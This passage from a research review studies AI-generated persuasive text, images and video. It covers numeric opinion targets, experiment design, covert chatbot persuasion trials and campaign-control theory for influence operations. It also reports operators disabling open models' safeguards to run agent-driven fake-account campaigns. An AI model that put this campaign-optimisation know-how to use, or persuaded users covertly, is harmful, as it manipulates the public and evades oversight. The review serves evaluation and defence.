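Tang and colleagues requested ten pictures at each of five values from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared ScoreDial with a prompt that stated the number and with MPGD-flow, a simpler guidance method that uses the same *R* but has no trained target input.

Because guidance pushes every picture towards a good score from *R*, they also built an independent scorer, called the auditor. They trained it on the same human ratings but with a different vision model, and did not use it to make the pictures. "Movement" in the table is the auditor's average score for pictures requested at 0.9 minus its average for those requested at 0.1.

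| Attribute | Number in prompt: error on *R* | MPGD-flow: error on *R* | MPGD-flow: movement | ScoreDial: error on *R* | ScoreDial: movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre grip | 0.267 | 0.003 | −0.02 | 0.013 | 0.29 |
| Room complexity | 0.391 | 0.024 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.41 |
| Food appeal | 0.260 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| Soap translucency | 0.260 | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.45 |

Stating the number in the prompt gave a larger error on every attribute than always producing a picture at 0.5, which would have given an error of 0.24. Stable Diffusion 3.5 dates from 2024, so newer generators may do better.

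For tyres, MPGD-flow missed its targets by only 0.003 as measured by *R*, the smallest error in the table, but its tyres for 0.9 looked no more slip-resistant to the auditor than its tyres for 0.1. Guidance changes whatever *R* responds to, which can include details that have little to do with how a tyre looks to people. ScoreDial had a similar problem when the researchers removed its trained target input. Its error on *R* for tyres barely changed, from 0.013 to 0.015, but movement fell from 0.29 to 0.04.

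As with scoring and revising text, a low error on the scorer that guided a picture is therefore no evidence that the intended quality changed. The auditor is a much better check, but it learned from the same ratings as *R* and would share any faults in them. It may also compress the scale, so people might see a larger change than the 0.29 it measured.

For tyres and soap, 15 raters each scored 40 ScoreDial pictures without knowing the targets. The targets explained 67% of the variation in average ratings for tyres and 79% for soap, equivalent to correlations of about 0.82 and 0.89. These respectable results show that people saw a change, but they don't establish fine control, because a perfectly consistent generator with only two positions would reach a correlation of 0.87.

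People can judge these attributes from the picture alone, whereas a picture's stance often depends on a caption. A scorer trained on a few hundred pictures about compulsory voting might learn to associate cheerful crowds with support, and guidance would then add cheerful crowds. ScoreDial shows that some visual qualities can be controlled numerically, but whether the method could work for stance is an open question.

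### Whether generated pictures persuade

Research on persuasive images mostly collects ratings of persuasiveness rather than measuring changes in opinion. *PVP* (2025), a dataset of about 28,000 images with roughly four ratings each, reports slightly higher persuasiveness scores for images generated by DALL-E than for images from Google search. The generated images also matched their intended messages better, which may explain the difference.

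Models may struggle to replace the human raters. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) points out that an image's persuasiveness varies with the viewer's personality and values, so there may be no single right score for a judge model to predict.

Video is not necessarily much more persuasive than text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites an earlier study titled "The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text". An experiment on generated video should therefore include a group that reads only the transcript, to show whether the video is more persuasive than its words alone.

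### What to score in a video

No published test appears to measure how closely generated videos match requested numerical opinion targets. Such a test would have to score at least four parts.

| Part | How it can change the stance | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The words state a position, and the tone of voice can make them sincere or sarcastic | Compare the transcript with the voice recording |
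| Pictures | Footage can support or undercut the words | Play the video without sound, with captions covered |
| Editing | The order of the clips decides who gets the last word | Rearrange the same clips |
| Music | A comic tune can turn praise into mockery | Change only the music |

As with memes, raters should also score the complete video, because its parts can combine in unexpected ways. A single frame is a poor substitute. Vasilakes and colleagues used only the first frame of each video in their dataset and acknowledge that this lost information.

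One way to score a video over time is to divide it into short segments. *Two Stage Context Learning with Large Language Models for Multimodal Stance Detection* (2025) describes MultiClimate, a dataset that divides 100 YouTube videos into 4,209 pairs of a frame and a spoken sentence, about 42 per video. Each pair has the label "support", "neutral" or "oppose". The pairs leave out music, movement and tone of voice, and the labels don't record how strong the stance is.

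The obvious way to combine segment scores is to weight each one by its length, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a one-minute video gives an opponent of compulsory voting 20 seconds (scored 0.1), spends 30 seconds refuting the objection (0.9), and closes with a 10-second appeal (1). The weighted average is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.1 + 30 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 1}{60} = 0.65$$

The video scores 1 on the five-level scale for compulsory voting because it leaves no reservation unanswered. The average counts the objection as part of the video's own position.

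Raters' scores for the complete video should therefore be the main result, with segment scores used to find which part made the video miss its target. Many viewers won't reach the end, however, and someone who stops after 20 seconds has seen only the opponent. Separate groups of raters could watch the first 20 seconds, the first 50 seconds and the whole video. If their scores differ widely, a single number can't describe the video, because the position viewers take from it depends on when they stop watching.

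### Which political requests generators accept

Refusals depend heavily on whether a request names a real person. In autumn 2025, NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* found that the video generator Sora made videos for 16 of 20 false claims then circulating. NewsGuard had left out claims about named public officials because Sora's stated policy was to refuse them. Around the same time, the journalism research group Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. It reported in Columbia Journalism Review that Grok allowed all of them, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, and Sora was highly restrictive.

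In October, Ahmed and Doyle repeated their spring tests of election disinformation on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). In related tests, Ahmed reports that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies in conversation (*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). A company's refusals in text are therefore a poor guide to what its image generator will make.

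Generators that people can download and run themselves can be more permissive. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, note that commercial video services block many requests for real politicians. They gave eight open generators 1,350 prompts about invented politicians, parties and countries, and each generator produced a clip for every prompt, 10,800 in all. The clips show scenes such as speeches, rallies and debates, and last between 1.4 and 5 seconds. Clips this short can pass for news footage but can hardly make an argument and also raise a reservation that they leave unanswered, so a test of intermediate targets would need longer videos or several clips edited together.

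Invented speakers also make sense for a stance test, because they keep viewers' feelings about a real politician from affecting the scores. But the refusal rate from such a test would be weak evidence of how often models refuse requests that name real people.

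## Testing whether the content persuades

A post can match its opinion target and still persuade nobody. Every rater might score "On balance, I'm slightly in favour of compulsory voting" at 0.6, but it gives an opponent no reason to reconsider. Other posts fail to persuade because their readers already agree, distrust the writer or scroll past.

Researchers often ask raters how persuasive a text seems, as in the tests of persuasive images, because this is cheaper than measuring changes in readers' opinions. But raters then have to predict how other people will react. A supporter of compulsory voting may call a post persuasive because it expresses their own view well, even if it doesn't move an undecided reader.

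*The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) compared people's judgments of persuasiveness with opinion change, though only in simulated readers. One AI agent argued about climate change with a sceptical agent, and people ranked the arguments. The two measures partly agreed, but people favoured knowledge-based arguments more than the agents did. This could mean that people misjudge what persuades, or that simulated sceptics don't respond like real ones.

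### The experiment

For compulsory voting, a test of persuasion could work like this:

1. Readers rate their agreement with the proposition from 0 to 100, among questions on other subjects that make the purpose harder to guess.
2. A computer randomly assigns each reader to a control group or to one of several opinion targets, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
3. Each reader in a target group reads one post from a pool that a panel has already scored for stance. Control readers read something of similar length on an unrelated subject.
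4. Everyone rates the proposition again.
5. Everyone, including the control group, rates it once more a few weeks later.
6. The evaluator compares the groups as the computer assigned them, then tells readers what the test was about.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them afterwards comes from the posts or from chance. The control group is necessary because people's answers also change for other reasons. Someone who meant 30 but clicked 10 will probably give a higher number the second time, and a news story may shift everyone's opinion between the first survey and the follow-up. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, reports that researchers treat both changes within a person and differences between groups as strong evidence of persuasion. A change within a person is much weaker evidence without a control group.

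Readers' starting opinions must also leave room for change on the scale. If most readers start at 95, even an excellent argument for the proposition will appear to have almost no effect. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) used ten issues on which earlier work had shown that people could be persuaded, and on which neither Democrats nor Republicans were already close to one end of the scale.

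*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this design. The 7,996 readers each gave their views on five propositions, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph for each one. Two of the paragraphs were written by people, two were AI-assisted versions of people's opinions, and one was a control text on a subject such as coral reefs or lighthouses. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position in the text than the human-written ones did.

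The AI versions' persuasive advantage depended on how much the AI had changed the impression a paragraph gave. The AI version moved readers 2.87 points further in pairs where the impressions differed most, but there was no significant difference in persuasion where raters saw the human and AI versions as similar.

In the main study, AI assistance made writers seem more extreme, but also clearer, more informative and more confident, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. Ratings of a writer's extremity correlated at 0.60 with ratings of confidence and at 0.52 with ratings of clarity. The same problem would arise in a test of opinion targets. If posts written for a target of 1 persuade more than posts written for 0.75, the reason could be their position or their confident tone. The distinction may not matter for an opinion controller, but an evaluator who wants to explain the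 result should have raters score confidence and clarity too.

Each target also needs many posts. If everyone assigned to 0.75 reads the same post, and that post happens to be unusually persuasive, the target itself will look persuasive.

### Moving towards a side or towards a number

Persuasion studies usually measure whether readers move towards the side a text argues for, whereas an opinion controller's equations predict movement towards the text's numerical position. Suppose a reader at 90 reads a post at 70 and moves to 88. The usual measure counts this as a failure because a supportive post made a supporter less supportive, but DeGroot's model predicts it.

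The average change can also hide the effect completely. Suppose half the readers start at 20 and half at 80, and everyone moves a tenth of the way towards a post at 50. They end at 23 and 77, so every reader has moved but the average change is zero.

The evaluator can test for averaging directly. If readers give the post a weight *w*, and the post stands at *T*, then

$$\text{opinion after} = (1 - w) \times \text{opinion before} + w\,T$$

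A line fitted to people's answers before and after reading should therefore be flatter in the target group than in the control group. Suppose the slope is 0.90 in the control group and 0.81 in the target group. Random variation in people's answers keeps the control group's slope below 1. The ratio of the two slopes is 0.9, so *w* is about 0.1. If the target group's average started at 40 and rose 3 points more than the control group's, the post affected them as if it expressed an opinion of 70, because 0.1 × (70 − 40) is 3.

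This would be a useful check on the panel's scores because it estimates the post's position from its effect on readers. But readers near the top of the scale have little room to move up, which also flattens the line. The evaluator should therefore check whether readers who started well above 70 moved down more than similar readers in the control group.

### Why to ask again later

An effect measured a minute after reading may not last. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a pilot test in which a chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, while a comparison version gave both sides. The two groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations during the test, 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when the difference was no longer statistically significant.

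Persuasive effects can also grow over time. Hovland and Weiss (1951) describe earlier research in which some opinion changes were larger after a delay than immediately after the message, which the researchers called the "sleeper effect". One explanation was that people at first discount a message because they suspect the communicator's motives. A follow-up can detect whether effects grow or fade, but only if the control group answers it too and similar numbers of people drop out of each group.

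### How many readers it takes

Persuasive effects are usually small compared with the differences between people, so these experiments have to be large. The number of readers needed in each arm, meaning each group in the experiment, is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of readers' answers and *δ* is the smallest effect the test should detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so if the true effect is *δ*, four out of five experiments will give a statistically significant result.

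If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 3-point effect requires about 1,090 readers per group, or about 6,540 for five targets and a control group. Tightening the significance threshold to allow for five comparisons with the control group requires about 1,620 readers per group.

| What the test should detect | Readers per arm | With adjustment for earlier answers |
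|---|---|---|
| 3 points between a target and the control group | 1,090 | 390 |
| 1.5 points, if half the effect remains at follow-up | 4,360 | 1,570 |
| 1 point between two targets | 9,810 | 3,530 |

The last column assumes that readers' earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. Adjusting for the earlier answers then reduces both the variance and the required sample by 64%. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the standard error of the main result was 0.018 standard deviations. With the same number of people and no adjustment, it would have been roughly 0.04, too large to detect the effect they found.

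The bottom row is the most important for opinion targets. Showing that posts for 0.75 and for 1 both persuade is much easier than showing that one persuades more than the other. A test with 1,090 readers per arm could easily show that both persuade but have little chance of detecting a 1-point difference between them.

### How far a message should stand from its reader

Psychologists studied how far a message should be from its audience's opinion long before language models existed. Bochner and Insko (1966), in *Communicator Discrepancy, Source Credibility, and Opinion Change*, used a topic with a natural numerical scale. They wrote nine versions of a message about how much people should sleep, with recommendations ranging from eight hours a night down to none. They told some readers that the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, and others that he was the director of a YMCA.

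Most people think they need about eight hours of sleep, so a lower recommendation was further from their opinion. When the author was the physiologist, readers' opinions changed more as the recommendation fell to one hour, but changed less when he recommended no sleep. When the author was the YMCA director, opinions changed most when he recommended three hours.

A common explanation is that a reader who disagrees with an author can either change their mind or dismiss the author. A YMCA director is easier to dismiss than a Nobel laureate, so the director's influence starts to fall at a less extreme recommendation. Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, had used cognitive dissonance theory to derive a similar prediction, that the effect of distance depends on the communicator's credibility.

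Modern theories disagree about how a message's influence depends on its distance from the reader's attitude. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes "similarity bias", in which a message loses influence as that distance grows. Bounded confidence is an abrupt version, in which messages beyond a set distance have no influence. Other theories predict that a distant message pushes readers away from its position. The table shows how each theory predicts a reader at 25 out of 100 would move, using invented strengths of influence.

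| Assumption | Post at 50 | Post at 75 | Post at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers move a fifth of the distance | +5 | +10 | +15 |
| The fraction falls steadily, from a fifth at no distance to zero at 100 points | +3.75 | +5 | +3.75 |
| Readers move a fifth of the distance but ignore posts more than 30 points away | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| The fraction falls to zero at 50 points, and more distant posts repel | +2.5 | 0 | −7.5 |

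If the first row is right, a controller designed to raise this reader's support should always request full support, and it would gain little from a model that can write at 0.5. In the second row, the best target is 0.75, and in the other two, only the mildest post works. The value of precise opinion targets therefore depends partly on which row describes real readers.

The evidence on how opinion shifts depend on distance is mixed. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, exposed people to others' opinions in one experiment and had them exchange opinions in another. Opinion shifts increased linearly with distance, as in the first row, and neither large differences nor dislike of the other person pushed people away. The review *Opinion dynamics* describes another study in which people converged more with peers they perceived as close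 to them, which fits bounded confidence better. The review also cites cases where factual corrections moved people in the opposite direction, but says that experiments have not yet found a reliable explanation for such shifts.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Bochner and Insko's readers changed their opinions more as the recommendation became more extreme, until it became absurd. A study that tested only positions short of that point would find a straight line. Ordinary political positions may rarely be as hard to accept as one hour of sleep. But people can dismiss a political opponent quickly, and an anonymous poster has none of a Nobel laureate's credibility.

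The sleep experiment also differs from a test of opinion targets because it varied the number of hours recommended, not the degree of support for a proposition. A message recommending three hours argues fully for three hours. A post at 0.6 on compulsory voting supports the proposition with reservations, which may make the post weaker as well as closer to an opponent's view. To reproduce the sleep experiment on this subject, a researcher would vary the fine for not voting and argue equally firmly for each amount.

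### What AI has done in persuasion experiments

The largest effects come from conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people across two experiments. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Some participants chatted with a model that argued one side, while a placebo group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. In the first experiment, some participants in the immigration half instead watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person making the case.

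On immigration, the video advertisement raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. This is the only direct comparison with an advertisement, and it covers four of the seven models. The minimum-wage advertisement failed to display, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. The estimated effect of the advertisement was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

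The second experiment tested newer models and had no advertisement. Averaged over both issues and both sides, the share of people taking the side the model argued rose by a net 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. All these figures count any support as 1 and everything else as 0, so a move from strong to mild opposition does not affect them. A test of opinion targets should therefore keep the full scale.

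Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the conversations for ten strategies. Opinions moved less in conversations where the chatbot hedged or acknowledged trade-offs. This suggests that posts written for intermediate targets may persuade less, since a post at 0.75 has to leave a reservation unanswered. But the study didn't randomly assign chatbots to hedge. They may have hedged more with people who were resisting, and the resistance would then explain the smaller change.

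Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour as well as opinions. In two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most of them, the model promoted a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. The control group discussed a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on the petition's website and submitted them.

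The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the sponsoring organization an average of 8p more from their bonus payment. In the second, the share who directed a 25p donation to the organization rather than an alternative rose by 6.1 points.

The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment it was 0.18. With so few conditions, neither result rules out a true correlation of 0.5. The result for giving people facts about the issue is more convincing, since this strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at producing signatures.

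Participants' own impressions had the same limitation. Opinions changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but signing did not increase (−0.15). A rater's guess about strangers is therefore unlikely to predict what they will do better than their own reports do.

The messages changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. A message can therefore get readers to act without changing their opinions.

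### Eight weeks with little effect

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, rather than because a paid survey requires it. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

- **Covert persuasion:** The chatbot argued against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
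- **Control:** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One overt conversation:** The chatbot had no such instruction for eight weeks, and then a chatbot in the final survey openly argued against the person's view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single overt conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, covert persuasion shifted opinions by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

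The 21 points are close to what Chen and colleagues found on immigration. The field experiment doesn't contradict the survey experiments, because the researchers reproduced the usual large effect in the same group of people. Weak models don't explain the small covert effect, because both of the chatbot's models had moved opinions by more than half a standard deviation in single conversations before the study began.

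Part of the explanation is limited exposure. People were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but they chose the subjects, and the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone, which raised the figure to 60% by the end.

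Exposure alone can't explain the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 on people who heard the argument because of their assignment, only a fifth of 0.36.

Timing may explain some of the rest. Survey experiments usually measure opinions within minutes, whereas someone in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing it was 0.14. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in this subgroup.

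These figures suggest that limited exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and delay perhaps for another two. The form of the persuasion is a plausible reason for the remaining factor of about two and a half. In the overt conversation, the chatbot argued about one subject, answered objections and used a median of 212 words. In a covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words, within a discussion of something else. People in the overt conversation could also tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

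Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect built up over time. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion heard an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. We don't know how long the overt effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled the planned follow-up when they found that the covert effect was so small.

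A single social media post is more like the covert mentions than the overt conversation. It is short, it can't answer objections, and nobody has to read it. An experiment that makes people read a post therefore measures how much the post persuades them once it has their attention, and the result should be reported that way.

### The link between target and effect

Chen and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against a policy, as did Velez and colleagues, while Hackenburg and colleagues always had them argue for the petition. None of these AI experiments assigned messages to different numerical positions, so the link between a model's opinion target and its persuasive effect is untested.

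The closest test varied the strength of the instruction between two levels. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, first used survey questions to measure where 43 models stood on various issues. They then had 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals for three minutes at a time with models from the liberal and conservative ends. They told some models to argue for that side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

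The models had no detectable effect without instructions to argue (−0.2 percentage points). Explicit instructions added 10.6 points. So a position measured with survey questions didn't predict persuasion, perhaps because the models gave balanced information when people asked about the proposals. The experiment also didn't assign different opinion targets, such as 0.6 for one conversation and 0.9 for another.

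Two of the AI studies weakly suggest that a message has less influence on people whose opinions are further from it. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when the model argued against their own party. In the field experiment, the overt conversation seemed to have less effect on people with stronger initial views, although this depended on the method of analysis. Both patterns fit this idea better than the idea that readers always move a fixed fraction of the distance. But partisans and people with strong views differ from others in many ways besides their distance from the message, so only an experiment that varies the message can show whether distance is the cause.

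Röttger and colleagues came closest to having the material for this test. In one condition of their main study, a model wrote a paragraph after receiving only a writer's agreement with a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 100. Readers then rated the position each paragraph expressed. The persuasion experiment left these paragraphs out and used only pairs in which the model had worked from bullet points. An inexpensive first test would show the number-based paragraphs to new readers and measure their opinions before and after. It would still need random assignment to different numbers on the same proposition, because the original numbers came from writers who also differed in other ways.

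A dedicated test could start with readers whose opinions are near 25 and show them posts at 50, 75 or 100. If readers moved a twentieth of the distance to the post's position, a more cautious guess than the fifth in the table, a post at 100 would move them 2.5 points more than a post at 50. If the fraction instead fell steadily to zero as the distance grew to 100 points, the two posts would move them equally. With a standard deviation of 25, an experiment would need about 1,570 readers per arm to detect the 2.5-point difference with 80% power, without adjusting for their earlier answers.

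## What this means for influence operations

A campaign can already get posts for or against compulsory voting from any capable language model, and it can get a few more levels of opinion by adding "mildly" or "strongly" to the request. Numerical control would add finer levels and let software choose the level for each account without a person writing the instruction. How much this would help a campaign depends on how audiences respond to opinions unlike their own, and on whether the campaign is trying to change opinions at all.

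### The campaign problem

*Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) treats campaigning as a mathematical problem. Ordinary agents hold opinions between 0 and 1 and repeatedly update them by averaging. Each period, one strategic agent can state any opinion, and it tries to get as many ordinary agents as possible into a target interval by a fixed date.

The target interval can come from a choice between options. Suppose three proposed fines for not voting are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale of severity, and each voter picks the one nearest their own opinion. A campaign for the middle fine needs opinions between 0.35 and 0.7, the midpoints between that fine and the other two. Because this interval is wide, most of the difficulty is in moving people's opinions into it.

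In the bounded confidence version, influence stops abruptly at a set distance. If that distance is 0.2, a voter at 0.3 takes full account of a post at 0.50 and ignores one at 0.51. Partly because of such jumps, the problem proved extremely difficult even with very few ordinary agents, one campaigner and ten periods. Hegselmann and colleagues could solve only some instances, and their tests suggested that random search would almost never find a good strategy. A real campaign would also face rival campaigns and have no reliable list of starting opinions. It might therefore not know which numbers to request, even from a model that matched every target exactly.

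In *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread*, DeBuse and Warnick used a simple rule instead of looking for the best strategy. Their "strategic" account states a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions and its own goal. Neighbours further from the goal get more weight, and the goal gets the same weight as the neighbour closest to it. For example, suppose the goal is 1 and the neighbours are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. In the main comparison, the weights were proportional to squared distance from the goal, which gives

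$$\frac{0.64 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.6 + 0.16 \times 1}{0.64 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.16} = 0.42$$

A post at 0.42 raises the most distant neighbour's opinion and slightly lowers the other two neighbours' opinions. An account that could write only at 0, 0.5 and 1 could only approximate this rule.

DeBuse and Warnick compared this strategic account with a "stubborn" one that always states the goal, in a simulated network of 50 ordinary agents. Ties form mostly between agents with similar opinions, but every pair has a minimum chance of connecting at each step. When that minimum was zero, an opinion at the goal ended up too far from everyone else's to influence them. At 0.001, the strategic account did better than the stubborn one, and at 0.01 the stubborn one did almost as well.

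The number of chance meetings probably explains the difference. An account that resembles nobody connects with one of the 50 agents about once every 20 steps at 0.001, but about once every two steps at 0.01. At the higher value, it has less need to keep its existing neighbours. Platforms that show people many posts from strangers may be closer to the 0.01 case, where careful positioning gains little.

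### What the theory assumes

The most important assumption is that people average the opinions they see. Even if they do, posts expressing intermediate opinions help a campaign seeking full support only if readers also give less weight to opinions far from their own or stop following the accounts that express them. The evidence that readers do this is mixed.

The models also assume that people take stated opinions at face value and that the intended number reaches them unchanged. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) reviews models in which a campaign acts directly on each person's opinion. In one of these, some strategy can bring everyone to any target, although extreme targets take much longer. This result doesn't account for readers who scroll past the campaign's content, because the equation has no term for them.

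Simulations with language models replace the averaging rule with agents that read and write posts. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, the researchers gave two to six agents an extreme opinion on the side each already leaned toward, and made them more active and harder to persuade. Even these small groups increased polarization, measured as the variance of opinions across the network. The effect was much larger when these agents' opinions never changed.

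These manipulators didn't need intermediate positions, since a campaign that wants to divide people can use the two ends of the scale. But the simulated network was fixed, so nobody could unfollow an extreme account. Losing followers is the main disadvantage of extreme posts in DeBuse and Warnick's model. The researchers have not validated their results with real-world data, so the two simulations mostly show how much the effectiveness of extreme posts depends on whether people can unfollow the accounts behind them.

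### Which writing errors would matter

Suppose a reader repeatedly sees one account's posts and gives each a weight of *w* against their own current opinion. If the posts scatter independently around their average with a standard deviation of *s*, the reader's opinion settles around that average and varies with a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{w}{2 - w}}$$

With a weight of 0.1 and a scatter of 0.10 in the posts, the scatter in the reader's final opinion is only 0.023. A constant offset of 0.05 shifts that opinion by the full 0.05, however many posts there are.

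The offset is also the easier error to correct, because anyone who measures it can request a lower number. Adjusting the requested number also corrects compression, except at positions the writer can't reach. Under simple averaging, a campaign can therefore correct most of the errors that would persist, and the scatter it can't correct mostly averages out.

Scatter reduces persuasion more under bounded confidence. Suppose a reader ignores posts more than 0.2 from their own opinion and moves halfway to any closer one. A perfectly accurate writer can move this reader by 0.10 with one post. With a scatter of 0.10, some posts land out of range and others fall short, so even the best target moves the reader by only about 0.034 per post on average. The campaign then needs roughly three times as many posts, which is a small obstacle when software writes them. Scatter is a more serious obstacle if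 one overshoot makes the reader unfollow the account.

A writer with only a few positions can fail to move a reader if the gaps between those positions exceed the reader's tolerance. For example, a reader with a tolerance of 0.2 who keeps seeing posts at 0.5 ends up near 0.5. If the writer's next position is 0.9 and its posts have no scatter, the reader stays near 0.5. Six evenly spaced positions would be enough to cover the whole scale for this reader. Random error can also help a writer with few positions. With a scatter of 0.10, about one in 44 posts written for 0.9 would fall below 0.7, within this reader's range.

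The models' inaccuracy in matching an opinion target is therefore weak protection against this kind of campaign. Tests of GPT-4o-mini, scored by another model, implied errors of roughly 0.09 to 0.15 for a single response. Errors of that size would slow a gradual strategy but not stop it, and newer models may well be more accurate.

### Reading the audience may be harder

A controller also needs accurate estimates of its readers' opinions. If those estimates have a typical error of 0.15, and its posts still have a scatter of 0.10, the combined error is about 0.18. In the bounded confidence example, this cuts the best average progress per post from 0.034 to 0.016.

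More posts may not fix this, because models often repeat their reading errors. A model that takes someone's sarcasm literally once will probably do so again. People also leave a lot out of what they write, as the baseball fans did when they complained about parking but rated the day highly. Many people never post about an issue at all.

Feedback is even harder, because the controller has to detect whether its last post shifted someone's opinion. The effect of one post is likely to be tiny compared with the ordinary variation in what that person writes. Even the eight-week field experiment needed thousands of people, surveys and a control group to measure its small effect.

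Some operators seem interested in learning about their audiences. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was developing AI-driven campaigns to sway opinion in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to a Lawfare podcast summary, the documents describe a system that collects millions of data points a day and builds psychological profiles. Another operation claimed to use machine learning to find influential voices and topics on social media. OpenAI could not verify the claim, and the operation's accounts gained no significant authentic engagement.

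Profiles and lists of influential accounts can help a campaign choose whom to address, but they provide much less information than an accurate opinion score for each person, updated after every post.

### What documented operations used AI for

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Local employees, apparently unaware of the Russian connection, wrote much of the centre's published research. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports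 that the people behind the accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles, pitch them to editors and write batches of social media comments. OpenAI found almost 100 articles across about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

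OpenAI rates the impact of such operations from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Iranian operation a 4 and the Russian one a 5 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). One of the Russian fakes, a recording about cutting off water to La Paz, prompted a denial from the Bolivian government. The denial shows that the story reached people who felt they had to answer it, but not how many people believed it. The outlets' follower counts don't show how many people read the articles.

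The campaigns described in a September 2026 New York Times investigation relied much more on AI. Groups in Iran, China and Israel used Chinese open-source models to run agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents opened fake accounts, wrote posts and coordinated the messages. US officials told the newspaper that the operators had turned off the models' safeguards in most cases. The story, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), calls the campaigns crude.

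One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 working accounts that published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). A co-founder said the accounts were part of defensive research, not an influence campaign, and that their comments had not boosted engagement much.

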